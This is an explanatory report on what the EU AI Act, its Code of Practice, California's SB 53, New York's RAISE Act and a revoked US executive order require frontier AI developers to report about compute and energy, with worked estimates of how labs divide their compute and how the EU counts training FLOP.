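# What frontier AI laws and codes require developers to report about compute

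## What does it mean to report compute?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Governments began writing it into rules for AI developers in 2023, largely because they can measure it. Chips are physical objects that use electricity and appear on invoices. Models that take more operations to train also tend, very roughly, to be more capable, so a legislator who wants to regulate only the few companies at the frontier can set a threshold number of operations and exempt developers below it.

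Five instruments contain rules on reporting compute, or something close to it: the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice that accompanies it, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Under these rules, "reporting compute" can mean anything from passing a compute threshold without anyone outside the company seeing it to publishing a figure.

### Operations and chip-hours

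A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. In a law, 10^26 operations is a count of these steps, equal to a one followed by 26 zeros. The count doesn't depend on speed, so a small cluster of chips can reach the same count as a large one by running for longer. Engineers measure chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which people often confuse with FLOP.

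The other common measure is the chip-hour, which is one chip occupied for one hour. Converting between the two measures requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the fraction of that speed it sustains in practice. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, peaks at about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so they run well below their peak in practice. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 290 days. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives $2 per chip-hour as the general industry rate, which puts the cost at around $140 million.

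### What the chips are doing

Training runs data through a model and adjusts its internal parameters. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, and every answer to a chatbot user uses a little compute. Dividing a developer's compute between these two activities, as people often do, leaves out most of the research. Before a company commits to the large run that produces a named product, it trains many smaller models to find out which ideas work. Some of these runs fail, and others produce models that are never released. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data to train the next one.

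Models increasingly do the research as well. AI labor is the research and engineering work that a developer's own models perform inside the company, such as writing code or launching and checking experiments. It uses inference compute, just as answering customers does, so anyone who classifies a developer's compute only by technical type will count the two together. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

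### One model, one company, and the division

Three different quantities go by the name of compute in policy debates, and most of the confusion comes from swapping one for another.

Training compute is the number of operations used to make a single model. Even for one model, which operations to count is a choice. The EU uses a cumulative total that includes the main training run and activities such as fine-tuning and private synthetic data generation.

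A company's total compute is everything its chips do over some period. Outsiders estimate it from electricity use, financial data and satellite images of data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because nobody outside Google knows how many of Google's chips the lab can use. Totals also appear in financial filings. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gave compute as the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The expense rose to $9.86 billion in the third quarter. The investment research firm Sacra points out that it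 covers more than serving customers.

Compute allocation is how the company divides that total among serving customers, capabilities research, safety research and other work. The division matters because chips are scarce, so compute used for one purpose is unavailable for the others. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even with the largest cloud companies investing nearly $700 billion in a year.

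A developer can record how it divides its compute among different uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log its workloads by type and chip-hours, and sketch a sample disclosure in which capabilities R&D takes 66% of a company's compute.

### What a rule can do with a compute figure

The simplest use of compute in these rules is as a threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. A developer calculates its compute and, if the total exceeds the threshold, takes on the duties that follow. The threshold alone doesn't require the developer to disclose the total, so outsiders learn at most that the total is above it.

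A rule can also require a developer to notify an authority that it has crossed a compute threshold or is about to. The EU AI Act requires this, and the 2023 executive order also required reports on training plans. These notices go to a government office, and the public may never learn of them.

Record-keeping is weaker from an outsider's point of view, because the developer calculates the figure, keeps it on file and hands it over only if the authority asks. The EU Code's Model Documentation Form, a template for technical facts about each model, takes this approach to training compute.

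Reporting can also mean publication. The clearest case comes from securities law rather than AI safety rules. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To list, they had to publish detailed financial documents, which included what each company had spent on compute for R&D.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Key dates | Status in December 2026 |
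|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (reporting rules) | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Signed October 30, 2023; revoked January 20, 2025 | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, with added duties for models with systemic risk | Duties for these models since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | In force |
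| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers that choose to sign | Published July 10, 2025 | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with added duties for large frontier developers | Signed September 29, 2025; effective January 1, 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers, after amendments | Signed December 2025; amendments in 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

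### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

All of these thresholds apply to individual models. In the best-documented case, OpenAI in 2024, one could learn very little about the company from a model's training compute.

Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so the $1 billion would be half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes "training" from "research", so Epoch AI combined the $3 billion and the full $2 billion into $5 billion of R&D compute. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips at the time, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

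Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends together gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, which is a wide range, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. For the other models, it estimated FLOP first and converted the result to dollars. Its estimate for GPT-4o, a flagship product, was between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model over the EU's threshold and under California's.

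Of $6.8 billion in total compute spending, about $500 million, or 7%, went to the final runs that produced released models, 26% to serving users, and the remaining two-thirds to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

The estimate calls for caution because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. The inference figure also presumably excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the estimate is reasonably consistent with later evidence. According to the audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI's total R&D costs for 2024, including salaries, were $7.81 billion, and its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. Each of Epoch AI's compute figures is below the corresponding total.

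### Was OpenAI unusual?

The listings of MiniMax and Z.ai made it possible to check. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took each company's R&D compute spending from its prospectus and compared it with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later. Their conversion from operations to money is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

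Dividing compute by the work one chip does in an hour gives chip-hours. They assumed utilization of 15% to 35% in ordinary training and less in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scored attempts at tasks and much of the work is inference. They then ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs.

Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai, and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its R&D figure covers fees to outside compute providers but omits its own hardware. The sample is only three companies, two of them far smaller than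 OpenAI, but final runs made up well under half of R&D compute at all three.

The share of compute used to serve customers varies much more. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference, which puts the serving share at 40%. It calls these numbers somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections and gross margin. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, taken from their prospectuses, give serving shares of about 21% and 5%. Epoch AI's later work suggests that OpenAI's share rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025. I would treat the 2025 estimate with caution, because OpenAI's accounts for that year, as reported by TechSpot, show $10.59 billion of R&D spending going to Microsoft alone and a total cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Accounting lines do not match uses of chips exactly, but these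 hint that more compute went to research than to serving.

The compute used to train each model can fall while the company's research effort grows, so a regulator who looks only at final training runs could mistake growth for a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

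### A sample developer

An invented company makes it easier to see what each rule would catch. The sample developer runs 400,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilization. That is 3.5 billion chip-hours, or about 5.0 × 10^27 FLOP. No real company has exactly this division:

| Use (invented figures) | Share | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 1,752 million | 2.5 × 10^27 |
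| Capabilities experiments and research agents | 39% | 1,367 million | 1.95 × 10^27 |
| Main training run | 6% | 210 million | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Private synthetic data | 2% | 70 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Safety research and testing | 3% | 105 million | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The size is realistic for a leading developer of two years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and more than four times that a year later. The main run uses 12% of the compute not used to serve customers, in line with the estimates for OpenAI and Z.ai.

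Safety takes 3% of the total, or 6% of the half that does not serve customers. Both are correct safety shares, and one sounds twice as generous as the other, so a percentage means little until the developer states what it is a percentage of. (The 6% happens to match the share of AI R&D compute that Anthropic estimated for its own safety work in that July week, as EconoTimes reported.)

At 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the main run exceeds every threshold in the EU, California and New York. If the developer reports that number, it covers only 6% of the computation its chips did, or 8% counting the synthetic data. A company with only 24,000 chips that used them all year for one run would report the same number. The sample developer could also triple its safety research by cutting experiments, or end that research entirely, without changing the reported figure.

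For simplicity, the table assumes 40% utilization for everything, which makes shares of chip-hours and shares of FLOP identical. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, as Denain and Wu note. If the sample developer's experiments and agents ran at 20% utilization while everything else stayed at 40%, they would still account for 39% of the chip-hours but only 24% of the FLOP. A rule that requires developers to report shares therefore has to specify whether to measure them in chip-hours or FLOP.

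## What must developers record about compute and energy under the EU AI Act?

A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must record how many operations the training took, how long it lasted, and the model's energy use. The EU's standard form lists the training time in both chip-days and calendar days.

The Act calls such a company a provider. Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to draw up technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. Two kinds of regulator can request it: national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Most of the list concerns other matters, such as the model's intended tasks, its architecture and its training data. Two items in Section 1 deal with compute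 and energy:

- Point 2(d) covers the computational resources used to train the model, with the number of floating-point operations as the example, along with training time and "other relevant details related to the training".
- Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may work it out from the computational resources.

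Both items apply to one model at a time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so an unreleased experimental model needs no file of its own. Whether the compute spent on it counts toward a later, released model depends on the Commission's counting rules. The item that mentions computational resources covers only those used to train the model, and the standard form does not broaden it. A regulator might still point to the opening of point 2, a broader request for relevant information on the development process, which could include failed experiments.

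Section 2 of the annex requires extra documentation for models with systemic risk, the most capable class. This documentation covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture but not compute, so frontier developers record the same compute information as much smaller ones.

### What companies that build on the model receive

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires a second set of documentation for downstream providers, the companies that integrate a model into their own products. Annex XII lists its contents, which do not include training compute, training time or energy. The closest items are the number of parameters and the infrastructure a company needs to integrate the model. The standard form covers infrastructure in a "required hardware" field about running the model, where a provider that offers its model only through an online interface can enter "N/A".

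A software company choosing between two models therefore has no right under Annex XII to learn which one took more compute or electricity to train. The company can only rely on what the developers choose to publish.

### The Model Documentation Form

The standard form comes from the Transparency Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers that sign the Code commit to documenting everything on the form, though they may use a different layout. Providers that don't sign must still document what Annex XI requires and use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

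Each field has checkboxes for who may see the answer. The entries below show how access differs, using the sample developer from the previous section. If it used 100,000 H100s for its main training run of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, the run's 210 million chip-hours would take 87.5 days. The energy entry comes from a calculation further on, and the inference entry is invented.

| Field | AI Office version | National authority version | Downstream providers |
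|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| Training time | 9 × 10^1 days; 9 × 10^6 H100-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training energy | 3.3 × 10^5 MWh | 3.3 × 10^5 MWh | Nothing |
| Inference compute for a stated task | 2.0 × 10^17 operations to generate 100,000 tokens | Same | Nothing |

In the AI Office version, the provider must give training compute to at least two significant figures and training time to at least one. It must give training time in wall-clock days (calendar days) and, for each type of chip, in hardware days (the number of chips multiplied by days). It must also explain what period it is measuring and how it measured or estimated the compute.

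The AI Office can use hardware days to check whether the compute figure is plausible. Nine million H100-days at peak speed would yield about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 3.0 × 10^26 implies a utilization of 39%, which is normal for a large run. If the provider had written 3.0 × 10^25, by mistake or on purpose, the implied utilization would be 4%, which would presumably prompt questions. The form also records the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which allow a second rough check. These checks are not an audit, since the provider calculates every number itself and the Code asks it to control the documentation for quality and integrity.

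National authorities get less detail on the first two fields. They see training time as one of four ranges (under one, one to three, three to six, or over six months) and compute only to its order of magnitude. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore look the same to them as one trained with almost three times as much.

### Estimating the energy

The form asks for training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. A provider without meter readings can estimate it from four inputs:

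energy in MWh = chips × kilowatts per chip × hours × data-center overhead ÷ 1,000

The sample developer's run used 100,000 chips for 2,100 hours. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, but each chip also needs a share of the server's processors, memory and fans, so this example uses an assumed total of 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The overhead factor, assumed to be 1.2, accounts for cooling and power losses, which means the building draws 20% more electricity than the computers inside it. The run's total is 100,000 chips × 1.3 kW × 2,100 hours × 1.2 ÷ 1,000, or about 328,000 MWh, which is an average draw of 156 megawatts for about three months.

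The energy figure depends heavily on what the provider counts. Counting only the chips at their rated power gives 147,000 MWh. Counting whole servers gives 273,000 MWh, and adding the building's overhead gives 328,000 MWh, more than twice the first figure for the same run. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) compares levels of measurement within data centers and recommends measuring the servers' combined energy use. The form lets the provider choose what to count but requires a description of the method, with a recommended length of 100 words.

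National authorities receive the energy figure in full, which undercuts the decision to give them only a rough compute figure. Dividing 328,000 MWh by the same power and overhead assumptions gives 210 million chip-hours. An official who knew the chip type and assumed a utilization between 30% and 50% could then estimate training compute at about 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. National authorities also receive the provider's description of how it estimated the energy, which may well name the chip.

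### When a provider can write "N/A"

A provider can enter "N/A" for training energy on the form if it cannot estimate the figure because a compute or hardware provider has not supplied critical information. The model provider must then state what type of information is missing. This exception could matter a great deal because developers often rent their chips, as OpenAI did in 2024.

Annex XI has no such exemption. If energy consumption is unknown, it allows an estimate based on compute. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained about the mismatch to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the law and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

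According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission had told the complainant that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. When Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry, she asked the Commission to clarify that position, to address the specific concerns about energy, and to meet her office by March 20, 2026. She closed the inquiry on October 8. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement, and an Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to rewrite the form.

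Lagodinsky's argument from the text seems stronger. The form's other fields also make the exemption hard to justify. The training-time field has no "N/A" option, and to fill it in, a provider needs to know how many days it used each type of chip. Multiplying those days by the chip's rated power gives at least a crude energy estimate. A cloud company might refuse to disclose its data-center overhead, but guessing an overhead factor of 1.2 when the true one is 1.4 would change the result by about 15%, which is small compared with the difference between counting the energy of the chips alone and that of the whole data center.

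A signatory that enters "N/A" also takes some legal risk, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Why total inference is missing

For inference, the provider picks a computational task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (chunks of text a language model reads and writes), and records how many operations the task takes on stated hardware. The form has no field for how often the model performs such tasks.

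The sample entry lists 2.0 × 10^17 operations for 100,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^12 operations per token. The sample developer used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to serve customers over the year. If one model did all of that work, it would have generated 1.25 × 10^15 tokens at that rate. The AI Office would need this token count to calculate the yearly total, but the form has no field for it. The form also has no field for tokens generated by research agents inside the company, so a developer could double its AI labor without changing any entry.

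A footnote to the form interprets the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI as covering both training and inference. It explains that the form asks only for the compute needed for inference because that depends on the model alone, while the energy used also depends on other factors. This reasoning has some merit, since the same model uses different amounts of electricity on different chips, and a downstream company may run it on servers the developer never sees. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the energy used for inference on the developer's own servers, where the developer can count tokens and read the electricity bill.

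Whether the Act requires more is open to dispute. *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, published before the Code, said that energy use from inference had not previously been addressed and proposed interpreting the Act to cover it. The form describes inference as part of the model's energy consumption but collects no figure for inference energy.

### Who holds the form, and for how long

The provider keeps the Code's Model Documentation Form itself and doesn't have to file it anywhere when it releases a model. It does have to publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. The AI Office can request individual items under its powers in the Act, including Article 91. Under the Code, national authorities go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another's model. Each request has to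 state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the regulator's task at that time.

Article 78 requires regulators that receive the information to keep it confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

Signatories have to update the documentation as the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Article 54 of the Act separately requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation available to regulators for the same period.

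A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Its commitments under the Transparency Chapter then cover only the modification, so its form would name the original model and record only the compute used for fine-tuning.

Open-source developers are exempt from these documentation duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so an open model above the EU's compute threshold will normally need the same compute and energy records as a closed one.

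### No common way to measure

Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set measurement methods for compute and energy through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission does not appear to have adopted one. The form's instructions on methodology begin with what to do "in the absence of a delegated act".

The Commission has been working toward a method for some time. Euronews reported in November 2024 that, according to Commission official Kilian Gross, a methodology could be put into a delegated act once it existed. His colleague Laura Jugel said the Commission had asked standards groups to look for a way to make documentation comparable. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, an undated page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, those groups have not yet delivered the standards, so the detailed documentation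 requirements remain undefined.

In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation for AI developers, which ran until May 15, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the responses feed into a study on measuring energy use in both training and inference, and possibly an energy label for AI. If the eventual method covers inference on real workloads, it could fill part of the gap in the form. For now, two providers with identical training runs can both follow the instructions and still record 147,000 and 328,000 MWh.

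*EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported in September on a different delegated regulation, easily confused with the missing one, that proposes a rating scheme for data centers with an IT capacity above 500 kilowatts. The scheme would rate each building on factors such as energy and water use, with the first labels due in 2027. The ratings would not show which models used the electricity.

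### The Digital Omnibus and the deadlines

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It did not change the documentation duty. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still requires developers to document the contents of Annex XI, and it keeps the open-source exemption and the unused power to set measurement methods. The main changes concern other parts of the Act and include later deadlines for high-risk systems and new prohibitions, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

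A change to Article 56 could affect the dispute over "N/A". The Commission now assesses whether a code of practice covers the duties in Article 53, taking account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Under the earlier wording, the AI Office and the Board made that assessment.

Providers have had to document new models since August 2, 2025. They have until August 2, 2027 to document models that were already on the market before the duty began, according to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, an alert from the law firm White & Case. OpenAI therefore has until the later date for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but got no grace period for GPT-5, which it released five days after the duty began. White & Case put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

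## Which computation counts toward the EU's training total?

The EU counts computation that contributes to a finished model's parameters or private training data. It excludes most of the computation used in the research that led to the model.

Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties, such as assessing those risks and reporting serious incidents. The article doesn't define "cumulative". Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly clarifies the term by including activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

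The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

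For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define "training compute" as only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if this figure exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A provider has to use the broader, cumulative count to determine whether its model has reached 10^25 FLOP.

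### What counts

The annex names three kinds of computation that providers must include:

- **Parameter updates.** This covers everything that directly changes the model's parameters, from the large pre-training run on general data to later fine-tuning.
- **Private synthetic data.** If a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider counts the computation that generated it, including any samples it threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100.
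- **Merged or reused weights.** Weights make up most of a model's parameters. If a developer combines the weights of several models, or starts a new model from an old one's weights, the compute that trained those weights counts too.

The list doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The scored attempts that a model learns from are private data it generates for training, so the natural reading is that they count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, shows how much this can matter with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

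### What does not count

The European Commission also gives examples of compute that providers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), if they are purely diagnostic
- compute that improves capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, or failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards
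- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to avoid storing their results in memory

Some of this follows industry practice. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, also excludes repeated calculations and discarded versions of a model from the count.

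Under these rules, the compute used for an experimental model that a company never releases counts toward a later model if the experimental model's weights go into that model. If the later model only trains on the experimental model's private outputs, the company counts the compute used to generate those outputs but not the compute used to train the experimental model. If the company only learns something from the experiment, none of the experiment's compute counts.

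The rules for counting synthetic data have some odd results. A developer that generates 100 samples and discards 99 counts the compute used to generate all 100, but if the experiment fails and it discards every sample, it counts none of that compute. A developer can also lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, because the Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data on the grounds that nobody may be able to tell such data apart from other public data.

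Distillation matters more, because a small model can get much of its ability from a large one and still stay below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP generating outputs from it and training a small model on them. The Commission could still designate the small model as having systemic risk under other criteria in the Act, but the developer's compute figure would not trigger that.

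### Two ways to calculate the total

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach multiplies four inputs:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilization. One official example is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilization:

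370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

(The guidelines give 6.5 × 10^23.)

The architecture-based approach starts from the model instead of the chips. For many large language models, a simple approximation works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the cost of processing one token. Producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In another official example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

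6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

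Estimates from the two approaches can differ by more than that. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With a gap that size, the same model could be put at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. They recommended that providers report both estimates and use the geometric mean. The Commission lets providers choose one method but requires them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

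Another weakness of the hardware-based approach is that it counts all the computation the chips performed and cannot separate it by activity. A provider that ran evaluations on the same chips as its training run would need records of each workload to subtract the evaluation compute.

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips typically perform twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double its FLOP count without using more chip-hours.

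### The sample developer's total

Before its main training run, the sample developer plans to use 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. That is 7.776 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives:

100,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The run finishes slightly early, after 87.5 days, and the final figure is 3.0 × 10^26. The developer then goes through the rest of its year:

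| Use | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 2.5 × 10^27 | No |
| Capabilities experiments and research agents | 1.95 × 10^27 | Generally no, but unclear for some work by agents |
| Main training run | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Safety research and testing | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, apart from any fine-tuning of the released model |

The EU total is 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP, ignoring the small amount of safety fine-tuning. That is 40 times the threshold, so the details of counting could not change whether the Act's strictest rules cover this model. The total is only 8% of the company's compute for the year.

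The 30% margin allows an error of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in either direction. It is meant to cover honest uncertainty, especially in estimates that providers make before training ends, but it is nearly as large as all the compute the developer uses for safety. Even if safety testing did count, a regulator could hardly tell from the total whether the developer had done any.

### Safety work falls on both sides of the line

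On a plain reading of the guidelines, the total includes some safety work and some capabilities work, and the Commission did not design it to separate the two. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons changes its parameters, so that compute counts. Testing whether the model refuses is diagnostic and does not count. Likewise, in capabilities work, pre-training counts but exploratory research into better pre-training does not.

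A developer that moved compute from red-teaming to refusal training would therefore raise its EU total without using any more compute for safety. Moving that compute to capabilities experiments instead would leave the total unchanged.

The guidelines appear to count safety fine-tuning, since they include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider might argue that it should not count, because recital 111 refers to methods intended to enhance capabilities and refusal training restricts them. Erben and colleagues caution against exempting safety training because it is often hard to distinguish from capabilities training and because safety techniques can make a model more capable. An exemption would also give developers a reason to label as much training as possible "safety".

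*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, raised the opposite worry, that counting modifications cumulatively could lead companies to avoid minor safety changes to stay below the threshold. This could only affect a model already very close to the threshold, because fine-tuning can take very little compute. In an example from Erben and colleagues, training Tülu 405B on preferred and rejected answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

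### What if an AI learns the lesson?

The research exemption covers compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". That describes a researcher who runs an experiment, studies the results and changes the training recipe. It is much less clear how the exemption applies when the researcher is an AI agent.

Suppose one of the sample developer's agents runs 500 small experiments, picks the best mix of training data and writes it into the settings for the main run, and no person studies the results. On a literal reading, the exemption does not apply because no human learned anything from the experiments. They would count under the general rule because they contributed to the model's capabilities. If everything in the "experiments and research agents" row counted, the EU total would rise from 4.0 × 10^26 to 2.35 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 47% of the year's compute.

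The other reading is based on the exemption's purpose, which is to separate computation that enters a model as weights or data from computation that only produces knowledge. On this view, it shouldn't matter who has the knowledge. Erben and colleagues propose a test that gives the same answer. They would ask whether the computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. An agent's exploratory experiments usually do neither.

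The second reading seems more workable, because a single experiment can improve several later models and the guidelines contain no method for dividing its compute among them. But this reading stretches the word "humans", and it leaves many in-between cases, such as a manager who approves an agent's one-page summary without looking at the experiments. The Commission could still clarify the question, since it notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 16 the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on the automation of AI research.

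### The objection to counting synthetic data

The industry submission, *Key concerns*, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. It argued that developers are unlikely to use an entire generated dataset in the final training run, and that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate the portions they do use.

The final rule avoids much of this problem because it includes discarded samples. A developer does not have to trace each sample it kept and can instead multiply the number of tokens in the whole batch by the operations per token. The sample developer's documentation lists 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so its 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for synthetic data corresponds to 50 trillion tokens.

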